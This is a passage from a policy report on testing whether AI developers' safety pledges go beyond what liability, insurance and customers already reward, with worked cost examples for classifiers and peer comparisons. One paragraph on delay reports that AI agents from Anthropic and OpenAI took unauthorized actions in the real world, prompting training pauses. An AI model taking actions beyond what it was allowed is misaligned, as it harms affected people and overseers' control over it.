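Four rounds of testing are worthwhile for society, since the fourth costs $2 million and avoids $2.5 million in expected harm. A firm that can lose only $150 million would do two rounds. If courts also trace only half of accidents to their source, it would do one. In that case, if liability is the firm's only reason to test, a pledge to do four rounds adds three rounds it would not otherwise do. Those three cost the firm $6 million and avoid $17.5 million in expected harm, but they reduce its expected liability payments by only about $2.6 million.

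The effects of these gaps don't always add together. If $200 million of the harm fell on people who could not sue, this firm would behave the same way, because the remaining $300 million in claims would still exceed its assets. But assuming that courts traced every accident, a firm with $1 billion in assets would do three rounds instead of four, because the fourth would save it only $1.5 million.

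The example assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. If courts regarded four rounds of testing as reasonable, a firm able to pay the full $500 million would do all four, because spending $8 million on tests would be cheaper than doing fewer and remaining liable. The firm with $150 million and a 50% chance of escaping detection would still do only one, because $2 million in testing plus an expected $3 million in damages is less than the $8 million cost of four rounds.

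The probability of an accident is the hardest number to find. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. An assessor can't simply turn these counts into probabilities, because coverage favors English-language media and highly visible cases. The AI Incident Database (2026) also warned that clusters in its records do not measure how often harms occur.

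For the largest developers, the limit on assets matters only when the harm is enormous. But Kahn wrote that losing a copyright class action in 2025 might have bankrupted even Anthropic, which investors valued at $183 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with the authors, whose books it had taken from pirated libraries. Copyright is one of the areas where liability is strongest, because the authors could identify their books and sue as a group.

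Law can also close some of the gaps. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. If this makes it easier to hold developers liable for AI failures in Europe, they will have more commercial reason to prevent them, and pledges to do so will add less to what they would do anyway.

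Liability can also discourage safety work. Delaney and colleagues pointed out that a company that studies how its models might misbehave creates evidence that it knew of the danger, which could make a court more likely to find it negligent. An assessor should subtract this expected legal cost when estimating the firm's private return on research or on publishing test results.

### The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

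Wrongful-death suits over chatbots come closer to meeting the conditions for liability to work well, because they involve an identifiable victim, a written record of the conversations, and a family able to sue.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. At about the same time, the company announced new protections, including a message that directs users to a suicide-prevention line when they mention self-harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. That November, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle this case and several others.

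The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. The next month OpenAI introduced parental controls, including alerts when the system detects signs of acute distress. It later began estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to minors.

The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but the companies were under other pressure too. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them in October. An assessor can't say how much of the change each of these caused, but that hardly matters for judging a new pledge. If a chatbot company pledged parental controls in late 2026, lawsuits, regulators and worried parents would already have given it strong reasons to provide them.

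The effect did not reach every company or every risk. According to Strauss and colleagues, Meta loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots even after the suits against Character.AI. The safeguards that followed the suits focus on minors and self-harm. A pledge to limit emotional dependence among adults, which may increase the time they spend with a product, would go further beyond what the courts have encouraged so far.

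### What insurers ask for

If insurers inspect firms and charge the careful ones less, the private return from lower premiums is easy to calculate. A measure that cuts an annual premium from $900,000 to $750,000 saves the firm $150,000 a year. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes slipping deliberate mistakes into AI advice to see whether staff notice them. It argues that companies that use AI would have a financial reason to run these drills, because insurers typically charge less to organizations with strong risk management.

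Many insurers, however, have been trying to avoid AI risks instead of pricing them. In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the American market, introduced optional clauses for general business cover that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. Brundage and colleagues attributed insurers' reluctance to a lack of good data and to risks that are new and could be catastrophic. They urged governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests.

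An insurance exclusion changes a developer's incentives even though it doesn't require the developer to do anything. A wealthy firm that must pay damages itself has more reason to take care than one whose insurer would pay without checking. A firm with few assets gets no such incentive, and its victims may go uncompensated.

Some specialist insurers do cover AI and set conditions. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses when an AI tool it has assessed performs worse than expected. The AI Underwriting Company links insurance to its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which covers security, safety, reliability and data protection. To stay certified, a company must have its agent tested at least every three months. The standard also includes safeguards against catastrophic misuse, so insurance can reward more than product quality.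 But these terms apply mostly to companies that sell or use AI tools. A developer that trains the underlying model may be affected only indirectly, through customers who need a certificate.

Insurance cover is small compared with the possible harm. Press reports in October 2025 put OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at $300 million or less, at most a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of the AI Underwriting Company, argue that audits would give insurers the data to offer more cover. They describe four levels of audit, but the two most rigorous are not yet feasible, so insurers will have to keep pricing the largest risks with little evidence for some time.

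### Which harms commerce neglects

The evidence only partly supports the common claim that commercial incentives lead firms to address everyday harms but neglect catastrophes and harms that affect many people slightly.

| Harm | Customers | Courts | Insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers or leaks that hurt a paying business | Strong reward for prevention | Contract claims are possible | Some specialist policies pay |
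| Death or injury of an identifiable user | Some reward, especially from parents | Strong pressure once families sue | Newer policies may exclude it |
| Copyright infringement | Some reward from business buyers | Strong pressure from organized owners | New AI exclusions may apply |
| Fraud or a cyberattack against an outsider | Little reward | Hard to trace to one developer | Victims' own policies may pay |
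| Small harms to very many people | Little reward, and sometimes a penalty | Little pressure unless victims sue as a group | Little or none |
| Catastrophe | Some reward as a by-product of reliability | Pressure only up to the firm's assets | Exclusions or low limits |

Diffuse harms fit the claim well. If a flattering chatbot leads 100 million people into bad decisions that cost them $3 each, the total harm is $300 million, but hardly anyone will sue over $3. Users may even prefer the flattery, so removing it could lose the firm money. Consistent with this, Strauss and colleagues found eight papers on misinformation from companies and 53 from universities, a much wider gap than in the two groups' publications as a whole.

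Catastrophes are harder to classify. Strauss and colleagues found that company research was concentrating on testing and training models before release, with growing attention to extreme risks. They attributed this pattern partly to researchers' beliefs about existential danger and partly to commercial motives. The growing attention to extreme risks suggests that companies don't simply ignore whatever customers and courts fail to reward, since catastrophe would then have been among the first subjects they dropped.

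Firms also have a commercial reason to prevent a catastrophe, because causing one would probably ruin them. Fear of ruin can justify a great deal of safety work and still leave most of the worthwhile spending undone. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion can halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, and that the catastrophe would destroy the company and cost the world $10 trillion. The measure is worth $200 million a year to the developer, even if no customer, court or insurer ever rewards it. If it costs $150 million a year, the developer has good reason to take it without a pledge. But society would gain $10 billion a year, so the measure would still be well worth taking at $500 million a year, when the firm would lose money on it.

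Competition weakens that fear. If releasing a model two months early would raise the same company's value by 1 percent, the company would gain $2 billion, ten times what it would gain in a year from halving the risk. A company that expects a rival to cause the catastrophe anyway gains even less from its own caution. Its executives may still want to prevent the catastrophe because they and their families would suffer from it. That motive belongs in the no-pledge scenario, although it isn't a private return because it earns the firm no money.

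An assessor therefore shouldn't treat a measure as additional just because it addresses a catastrophic risk. Cheap precautions against catastrophe may be worth taking for the firm's own survival, so the case that a precaution is additional is stronger the more it costs or delays release. When harms are diffuse, a firm may not take even a cheap measure unless it has pledged to, particularly if the measure makes the product less popular.

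## The investment test: comparing a measure's cost with its private return

Once the assessor has estimated what a measure earns a firm from customers, courts and insurers, the next job is to compare that sum with what the measure costs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the incremental cost of the pledged measure.
2. Add up the private return, counting only what the pledged measure earns beyond the no-pledge scenario.
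3. Subtract the cost from the return.
4. Repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible figures.

As a formula,

N = (R₁ − R₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

R₁ and C₁ are the private return and cost of the pledged measure, R₀ and C₀ are those of whatever the firm would have done instead, and N is the firm's net gain from the change. The measure passes the test and counts as additional if N is negative, meaning the change loses the firm money. It fails if N is positive, because a firm that cared only about profit would have taken the measure anyway.

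An assessor who subtracts the costs of what the firm would have done anyway also has to subtract the returns, which are easy to forget. The developer that pledged five weeks of testing per model, at a cost of $700,000, would otherwise have done two weeks for $400,000. If the first two weeks save it $600,000 by catching faults that would have driven customers away, and the other three save $250,000, the whole program saves $850,000 and looks profitable. But the three weeks that the pledge added cost $300,000 and save only $250,000, so N is −$50,000 and the extra testing passes. The assessor can split the program this way only because the firm's record shows that it would have stopped at two weeks.

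When costs and returns fall in different years, the assessor has to discount them, because a dollar next year is worth less to a firm than a dollar today. The assessor divides each year's net gain by (1 + r)ᵗ, where t is the number of years from now and r is the return the firm requires on its investments. Suppose a monitoring system costs $10 million now and saves $4 million at the end of each of the next three years. At a required return of 8 percent, those savings are worth $10.3 million today, which is more than the system costs, so it fails the test. At 15 percent they are worth only $9.1 million, so it passes. A company can therefore make a profitable measure look as if it goes beyond commercial interest by overstating the return it requires.

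The assessor should be confident in a verdict only if N has the same sign across the plausible range of estimates. If the three extra weeks of testing might save between $150,000 and $400,000, N ranges from −$150,000 to $100,000, and the assessor should call the result uncertain.

### Which form of the test suits which measure

The three forms of investment analysis used for carbon offsets each suit a different kind of AI safety measure.

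Cost alone is enough to judge a measure that earns the firm nothing, such as a developer's pledge to fund university research on air purifiers that would slow a pandemic. Few measures inside a company are this simple, since most also improve a product or reduce legal risk.

Investment comparison analysis suits a choice between two ways of doing something. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to test them, so such a firm might realistically be choosing between using its own staff and hiring an outside organization. If outsiders cost $600,000, staff cost $400,000, and the outsiders' independence brings in an extra $50,000 in business, then N is −$150,000 and the pledge to use outsiders passes the test.

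Benchmark analysis suits measures that require a large payment now and bring savings over many years, such as a more secure data center. Deployment classifiers are better suited to investment comparison because most of their cost recurs with every request, so the assessor can compare a year of running the models with classifiers to a year without them.

### What deployment classifiers cost

Classifiers are a good case for the test because developers have published figures on how much extra computing power the classifiers need and how many harmless requests they block.

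Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in February 2025, described a system that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and had "moderate additional compute costs". When Anthropic announced a cheaper replacement in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it reported that the first system had needed 23.7 percent more computing power and presented this as a drawback that made its models more expensive to use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper by the researchers who built the replacement, said that the first system's overhead and refusals had limited its use in real products. A company has reason to call a cost moderate when it introduces a system and to stress the same cost when it introduces a better one.

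Cunningham and colleagues reported that their final system cost a fortieth as much to run as an earlier design. That design was an intermediate version that cost about 50 percent more than the 2025 system, so the comparison can mislead. If the 2025 system added 23.7 percent to running costs, the intermediate version would have added about 36 percent, and a fortieth of that is 0.9 percent. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1 percent for the final system on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Compared with the 2025 system, the added cost fell by a factor of about 24.

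Most of the saving came from using less computation to check ordinary conversations. In an intermediate two-stage version, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to a larger one. The final system replaced the small classifier with a probe that reuses calculations the model has already made, so screening adds almost no computation. The refusal rate on harmless requests fell from about one in 260 to one in 2,000.

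In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that classifiers against biological weapons made up "close to 5%" of the cost of running some models. He added that they cut into the company's margins, and that the company kept them because "using them is the right thing to do". His figure may be higher than the 1 percent for the new system because it covers older classifiers or cheaper models. A classifier that costs five cents adds 1 percent to the cost of a model that does the same work for $5, and 5 percent if the model does it for $1. Anthropic's choice of Opus, an expensive model, would then make the new system look especially cheap. Amodei had a reason to pick models for which the sacrifice looked large, since he was arguing for government rules in the same essay.

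When OpenAI announced its gpt-oss-safeguard models, it reported that safety reasoning had used up to 16 percent of total computing power in some recent launches. Its systems also use small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs a slower review. The 16 percent is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 5 percent, because it is a maximum and the reviews covered images, video and self-harm as well as biology. Some of that work prevents scandals and lawsuits, so it has a much higher private return than a filter for weapons research.

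### A worked example

Suppose a firm spends $1 billion a year running its models, and classifiers bring it a private return of $30 million a year after subtracting sales lost to mistaken refusals. If the classifiers add 5 percent to running costs, they cost $50 million a year and N is −$20 million. The firm would not run them for commercial reasons, so a pledge to run them counts as additional. If they add 1 percent, they cost $10 million and N is $20 million. The firm would want to run them anyway, so the pledge would not count as additional. The break-even point is 3 percent, where the cost and the return are both $30 million.

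The $30 million is the least reliable number in the example, so the assessor should vary it. The table gives N, in millions of dollars a year, for returns 50% lower and 50% higher.

| Computing overhead | Return of $15m | Return of $30m | Return of $45m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +5 | +20 | +35 |
| 3% | −15 | 0 | +15 |
| 5% | −35 | −20 | −5 |
| 23.7% | −222 | −207 | −192 |

The verdicts at 1, 5 and 23.7 percent stay the same under these changes, but the verdict at 3 percent depends entirely on the estimated return.

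Mistaken refusals matter less unless they drive customers away. If the firm earns $1 billion a year in gross profit and loses it in proportion to the requests it wrongly blocks, a rise in mistaken refusals from 0.05 to 0.38 percent of requests costs $3.3 million a year. That lowers the break-even overhead from 3 percent to about 2.7 percent. The true cost could be much higher if the refusals fall mainly on a few customers, because a drug company that was refused every day might take its whole account elsewhere.

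A shortage of chips can matter more. The example assumes that the firm can buy extra computing power at the usual price. If it has no spare chips, running the classifier means serving fewer paying customers, and each dollar of computing might have brought in $2 of revenue. The classifier then costs twice as much, and the break-even overhead falls to 1.5 percent. At an overhead of 1 percent, the firm still gains $10 million, so the pledge still fails the test.

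When a better design cuts the overhead from 5 percent to 1 percent, the classifier becomes less additional because the firm now has its own reason to run it, but it protects the public at least as well as before. An official who wants pledges to have an effect should welcome this and ask the firm to pledge something else. A rule that gave credit only for unprofitable measures might reward firms for keeping their safeguards expensive.

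The verdict also depends on when the test is applied. For the invented firm, a pledge to run classifiers would have been very demanding at the 2025 overhead but not with the 2026 system. If the firm found the cheaper design because of the pledge, the pledge deserves some credit, even though it now looks redundant. Anthropic's experience may be an example. Its published safety policy led it to release Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with extra protections, known as ASL-3, and it introduced its biological weapons classifier at about that time. In describing its later Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic wrote that the policy had been an effective "forcing function" for those protections, because a public goal helped many departments work together. This is the company's account of its own policy, so an assessor would want supporting internal plans or budgets.

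### The temptation to drop classifiers

Amodei worried that companies might start removing their classifiers to save money. Some of Anthropic's competitors had classifiers and others did not, and in his account nothing required a company to keep them. He called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by abandoning a precaution but all lose if everyone does.

Suppose two firms each run classifiers with a 5 percent overhead, as in the example. Either firm gains $20 million a year by dropping its classifiers, whatever the other does. But dropping them makes a disaster more likely, and a disaster would alarm customers and regulators, which would hurt both firms. Suppose this added risk costs the other firm $25 million a year. If both firms drop their classifiers, each gains $20 million from its own decision and loses $25 million from its rival's, so each is $5 million a year worse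 off than if both had kept them.

An assessor has to apply the test to one firm at a time, assuming that its rivals do what they would have done without the agreement. An assessor who considered the two firms together would see that keeping the classifiers is profitable and might wrongly conclude that an agreement to keep them adds nothing, even though each firm would drop them if left alone. The dilemma disappears when the overhead falls to 1 percent, because a firm that dropped its classifiers would then lose $20 million a year.

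Firms can be tempted to cut even a small overhead when profit margins are thin. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, gave Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11 percent, or about $1.8 billion. If running models took 40 percent of revenue, and classifiers took 5 percent of that, the classifiers would cost $336 million a quarter. Dropping them would raise operating profit by almost a fifth if no customers left. If classifiers took only 1 percent, the gain would be under 4 percent. The 40 percent is an assumption, and Amodei's 5 percent applied only to some models, so the real gain is probably smaller.

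### Evidence on other costs

For most other measures, the published figures are shares of a budget, single examples or descriptions with no price.

Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026 went to safety work (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The company chose the week and decided what counted as safety. It published the estimate in September, while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic wrote that it expected such numbers to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace. It also planned to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor the numbers.

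To use the 6 percent in the investment test, an assessor would need to know the total budget and the share the firm would have spent on safety anyway. If a firm spent $5 billion a year on computing for research, 6 percent would be $300 million. If it would have spent 4 percent without a pledge, because safety work improves its products, the pledge's incremental cost would be only $100 million.

The price of the chips may understate what safety research costs. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. Taking chips from customers reduces their service now but does not delay new capabilities. Taking chips from capability research delays those capabilities and gives safety researchers more time. Which source leads to the smaller loss for customers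 depends on how much they would gain once the laboratory finished its period of rapid progress. Gan counts the services that customers lose, not the laboratory's profits, so the results do not give N directly. But an assessor should ask a firm where the chips for its safety research came from, because the cost to the firm depends on what those chips would otherwise have earned.

Gan's model also shows how large a benefit the investment test deliberately excludes. In one scenario, extra safety research paid for by customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25 percent to 14 percent. That reduction would be the main reason to want the pledge, but it would hardly affect the private return because nearly all of the benefit would go to people outside the firm.

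AI is making some safety research cheaper. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a project, with results published in April 2026, in which Anthropic gave nine AI agents a safety research problem. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. Anthropic chose the problem and sells the model that did the work, so the results may overstate the agents' ability. The $18,000 also excludes the cost of the staff who set the problem and checked the answers. Still, if such research keeps getting cheaper, firms will do more of it for commercial reasons, and a pledge to do a fixed amount will add less each year to what they would have done anyway.

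**Outside evaluations.** The fee may be a small part of what an evaluation costs a developer. Its staff have to set up access and answer questions, and the evaluators may learn secrets. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind the assessment's main conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A developer that can redact a report faces a lower cost than one that has to publish everything, so its pledge is less demanding.

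An assessor who has no price for a measure can estimate its cost by adding up the components. Suppose an evaluator charges $800,000, ten of the developer's staff each spend three weeks at $8,000 a week, and computing costs $200,000. The total is $1.24 million. If the developer values the risk of a leak at anywhere from nothing to $3 million, that risk affects the verdict more than the other costs combined.

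The same method works for the cost of complying with a rule or a written pledge. If each year a developer needs four extra employees at $250,000 each to keep records and write reports, plus $300,000 of legal advice, compliance costs $1.3 million a year. A company that opposes a rule has a motive to overstate this cost, perhaps by including staff it already employs, while the official who proposed the rule has a motive to understate it. The assessor should ask both for a list of the new tasks and price only those that the firm doesn't already do.

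**Delay.** In September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that Anthropic had briefly stopped some training and cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had also paused some work on its models. Both companies had endorsed an open letter on slowing frontier development, and Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. But AI agents from both companies had recently taken unauthorized actions in the real world, which gave the companies commercial and legal reasons to stop, so the pauses alone don't show that the letter made a difference.

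The cost of pausing a training run depends on whether the firm can use the chips for other work. If the run uses $3 million of computing power a day, a ten-day pause costs $30 million when the chips sit idle. If the firm can move most of them to other work and loses only a fifth of the computing power's value, the pause costs $6 million. Any revenue lost because the model comes out later adds to this cost and may be much larger.

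### Where the test misleads

Developers often keep these costs secret and can choose which ones to reveal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed that companies log every use of their computing power and publish the totals by type. The logs were meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but they would also show how much computing power goes to safety. Dean and Larsen argued that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that error is a share of all the company's computing power, the logs would be too imprecise to measure the cost of a classifier with an overhead of 1 percent.

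Firms may also choose what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything a developer spends to produce a finished system, because a narrow definition would let developers leave costs out. That advice is for rules that apply only above a certain level of spending, which give developers a reason to understate their costs. A developer that wants credit for safety has a reason to overstate what it spends on safety, and may count work it would have done anyway.

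Much of the work serves both safety and the product. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, concluded that the boundary between capabilities research and other research is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They preferred to count doubtful work as capabilities research, so that companies could not avoid a limit by renaming projects. Someone judging whether a safety measure goes beyond commercial motives can similarly treat doubtful work as something the firm would have done for its products.

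Joint costs are fairly easy to handle if the no-pledge scenario is clear. Suppose a team costs $20 million a year and tests models for both product faults and dangerous abilities. If the firm would have kept a $17 million team for the product tests alone, the incremental cost of the safety tests is $3 million, even though an accountant might split the total evenly and assign $10 million to safety.

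AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed requiring developers to devote a minimum share of computing power to safety and to publish nearly all the code and results from that share. Auditors could then check publication without having to decide whether each project was really about safety. Publication would also make a pledge more likely to go beyond what the firm would have done anyway, because research that rivals can copy is worth less to the firm that pays for it.

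Reputation is hard to price even when a company clearly cares about it. In 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned in its filing of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute, whatever the outcome in court, and said that customers might delay or cancel purchases. But the refusal may also have led other customers to trust the company more, so an assessor could not be confident whether it raised or lowered the firm's revenue.

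The company warned in the same filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so premiums can't measure the value of preventing one. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits. The warnings show which losses a firm has considered, but not how likely those losses are.

What a firm says about its costs also depends on the audience. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic's filing played down its willingness to pay real costs for safety because the company wanted to look normal to investors. Amodei's essay for the public drew attention to one of those costs. If a firm gives officials a higher cost figure than it gives investors, the two figures suggest a likely range, and an assessor should use both.

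### Firms that act on their values

The formula assumes that a firm wants only money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Such a firm might run unprofitable classifiers without a pledge, as Amodei's explanation suggests Anthropic did, and the investment test would then give the wrong result.

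One correction is to estimate V, the largest loss the firm would accept on principle. The pledge passes only if N + V is negative. The invented firm loses $20 million a year on classifiers at a 5 percent overhead. If it has already accepted a loss of $25 million a year on a similar measure it had not pledged, V is at least $25 million and the classifiers fail. The assessor should base V on what the firm has already given up, because any company can claim good values without giving anything up.

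A legal duty to balance interests is only weak evidence about V, since it does not specify how much money the firm should give up. Anthropic's filing describes a trust with no financial stake that can generally elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz judged that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He also observed that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. One would expect this from a firm that accepts modest losses for safety but not losses large enough to put it behind its rivals.

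Firms also make the opposite error and leave profitable work undone because nobody is responsible for it or managers are busy. If Anthropic is right that its policy helped departments coordinate, a pledge can add something even when N is positive. The investment test can't detect this effect, so the assessor has to look for earlier plans that stalled until the firm made its pledge.

### Grading the verdict

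With so much uncertainty, a simple pass or fail loses useful information. The offset study *Investment Additionality in the CDM* proposed grading projects by how many percentage points the credits added to their annual return. Projects that captured landfill gas or made biogas typically gained much more from credits than wind and hydroelectric projects did. For the 26 percent of projects that gained under two points, it was hard to be sure that they would not have gone ahead without the credits, and the study suggested rejecting such projects unless their developers could prove additionality another way.

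A safety pledge brings in no credits, so an assessor can't copy this calculation exactly. A reasonable substitute is the share of the incremental cost that the private return fails to cover. For the invented firm, with a private return of $30 million, it gives these results:

| Computing overhead | Cost | Share of cost not covered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | $237m | 87% | Very likely additional |
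| 5% | $50m | 40% | Probably additional |
| 3.2% | $32m | 6% | Uncertain |
| 1% | $10m | None | Probably not additional |

At 3.2 percent, the classifier passes, but a small error in the estimated return would reverse the result. As with the offset projects that gained less than two points, the firm should get no credit for the pledge unless other evidence supports it, such as a budget from before the pledge that left out the classifier.

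The cutoffs between these verdicts are matters of judgment and should depend on how well the assessor knows the return. A shortfall of 40 percent would deserve only "uncertain" if the return could plausibly be twice the estimate. The assessor should also lower the grade if the firm has a record of paying for safety on principle. If the firm has no such record and its rivals have started to drop their classifiers, the same shortfall would be strong evidence that the pledge matters.

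## The common-practice test: surveying what comparable firms do

Unlike the investment test, the common-practice test doesn't require an estimate of private return, which an outsider can easily get wrong. If most comparable firms take a measure without having pledged it, they probably have their own reasons, and the pledging firm probably shares them. But the test is hard to apply to AI because there are few comparable firms, most of them have made the same pledges, and many reveal little about what they do.

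### Running the test

The assessor works through six steps:

1. Choose the peer group.
2. Define what counts as the same measure.
3. Find out whether each peer takes it.
4. Leave out peers that have pledged it.
5. Compute the share of the remaining peers that take it.
6. Look for essential differences between those peers and the pledging firm.

The peer group excludes the firm that made the pledge, and which other firms belong in it depends on the measure. A company that lets anyone download its model has no reason to guard that model's weights, so it is not a peer for judging a pledge on security, though it may be one for judging a pledge on testing.

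How the measure is defined matters just as much, and it is safest to try several definitions. Suppose the hypothetical developer that pledged five weeks of testing for each model has ten peers. Three have made the same pledge, and the other seven test their models for different lengths of time. As with carbon offsets, F is the share of comparable firms that take the measure, and the measure is common practice if F is above 0.2 and more than three firms take it.

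| Definition of the measure | Peers that meet it | F | Common practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any testing | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | Yes |
| At least two weeks | 4 of 7 | 0.57 | Yes |
| At least five weeks | 1 of 7 | 0.14 | No |

Two weeks is the most demanding standard that still counts as common practice. It is a reasonable estimate of what the developer would have done without the pledge, and in this case it matches the developer's own record. So the pledge adds about three weeks.

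Essential differences can change the result. Suppose two of the four peers that test for at least two weeks do so only because a government customer insists on it, and the pledging developer has no such customer. Their testing is weak evidence of what this developer would do, so the assessor stops counting them as similar. F falls to 2/7, or 0.29, and two weeks of testing is no longer common practice because two firms are too few. A law that binds the peers but not the pledging developer has the same effect.

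### What public documents show

Most of what outsiders know about safety practices comes from the companies' own publications. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these publications to score the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program for detecting disloyal staff, and looked for evidence published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. On average, the companies met 53 percent of the indicators, with scores ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI.

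A company scored zero on an indicator whenever the researchers found no adequate documentation, so the scores measure openness as well as practice. For example, Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI got credit for red-teaming by outsiders but not by their own staff. Companies that have outsiders attack their models probably also test them in-house, so some internal testing likely went unreported. The scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated images and audio, but many of them made no models that produce either. An assessor should leave those companies out of the peer group for that measure.

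Some of the results may show what companies would have done anyway. All 16 reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than a year to act, so the researchers suspected that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. If so, part of that group's high score reflects work it would have done without signing. The researchers could not test this because they scored each company only once. They recommended that companies report on their actions about six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they had changed course.

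METR's comparison of 12 company safety policies covers promises rather than practice. In the December 2025 version, 11 policies included measures to secure model weights, nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine said when or how often the company would test, and eight gave conditions for halting development. (Some companies have since weakened their pledges to pause, so the last figure may be out of date.) Treating these promises as practice would give an F of 11/12, or 0.92, for weight security. Wang and colleagues found documented weight-security practice at only about a third of their companies. The companies and dates differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the difference between promising security and showing evidence of it. Because a published policy is itself a pledge, METR's comparison is more useful for identifying firms to leave out of the count than for computing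 F.

### Questionnaires, grades and audits

A questionnaire can cover details that companies don't normally publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines a questionnaire with public documents. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, sent out 35 questions in April 2026 and got answers from five companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on evidence available by June 3.

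| Company | Overall grade | Grade for risk assessment | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | No |
| xAI | F | D− | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

Grades reflect quality, which a yes-or-no count misses, but an assessor can't turn them into a value of F. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, so two companies with the same grade may do different things. Some indicators also have little to do with safety measures, such as whether the company answered the questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

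Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies like itself that release their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This objection is reasonable for some measures, such as deployment classifiers, which Mistral can't run on a customer's own computers. It is much weaker for testing before release, which Mistral could do as easily as anyone and which matters more when the developer can't recall the model. The institute's views are more likely to have affected the grades than the answers it published from companies about their own testing.

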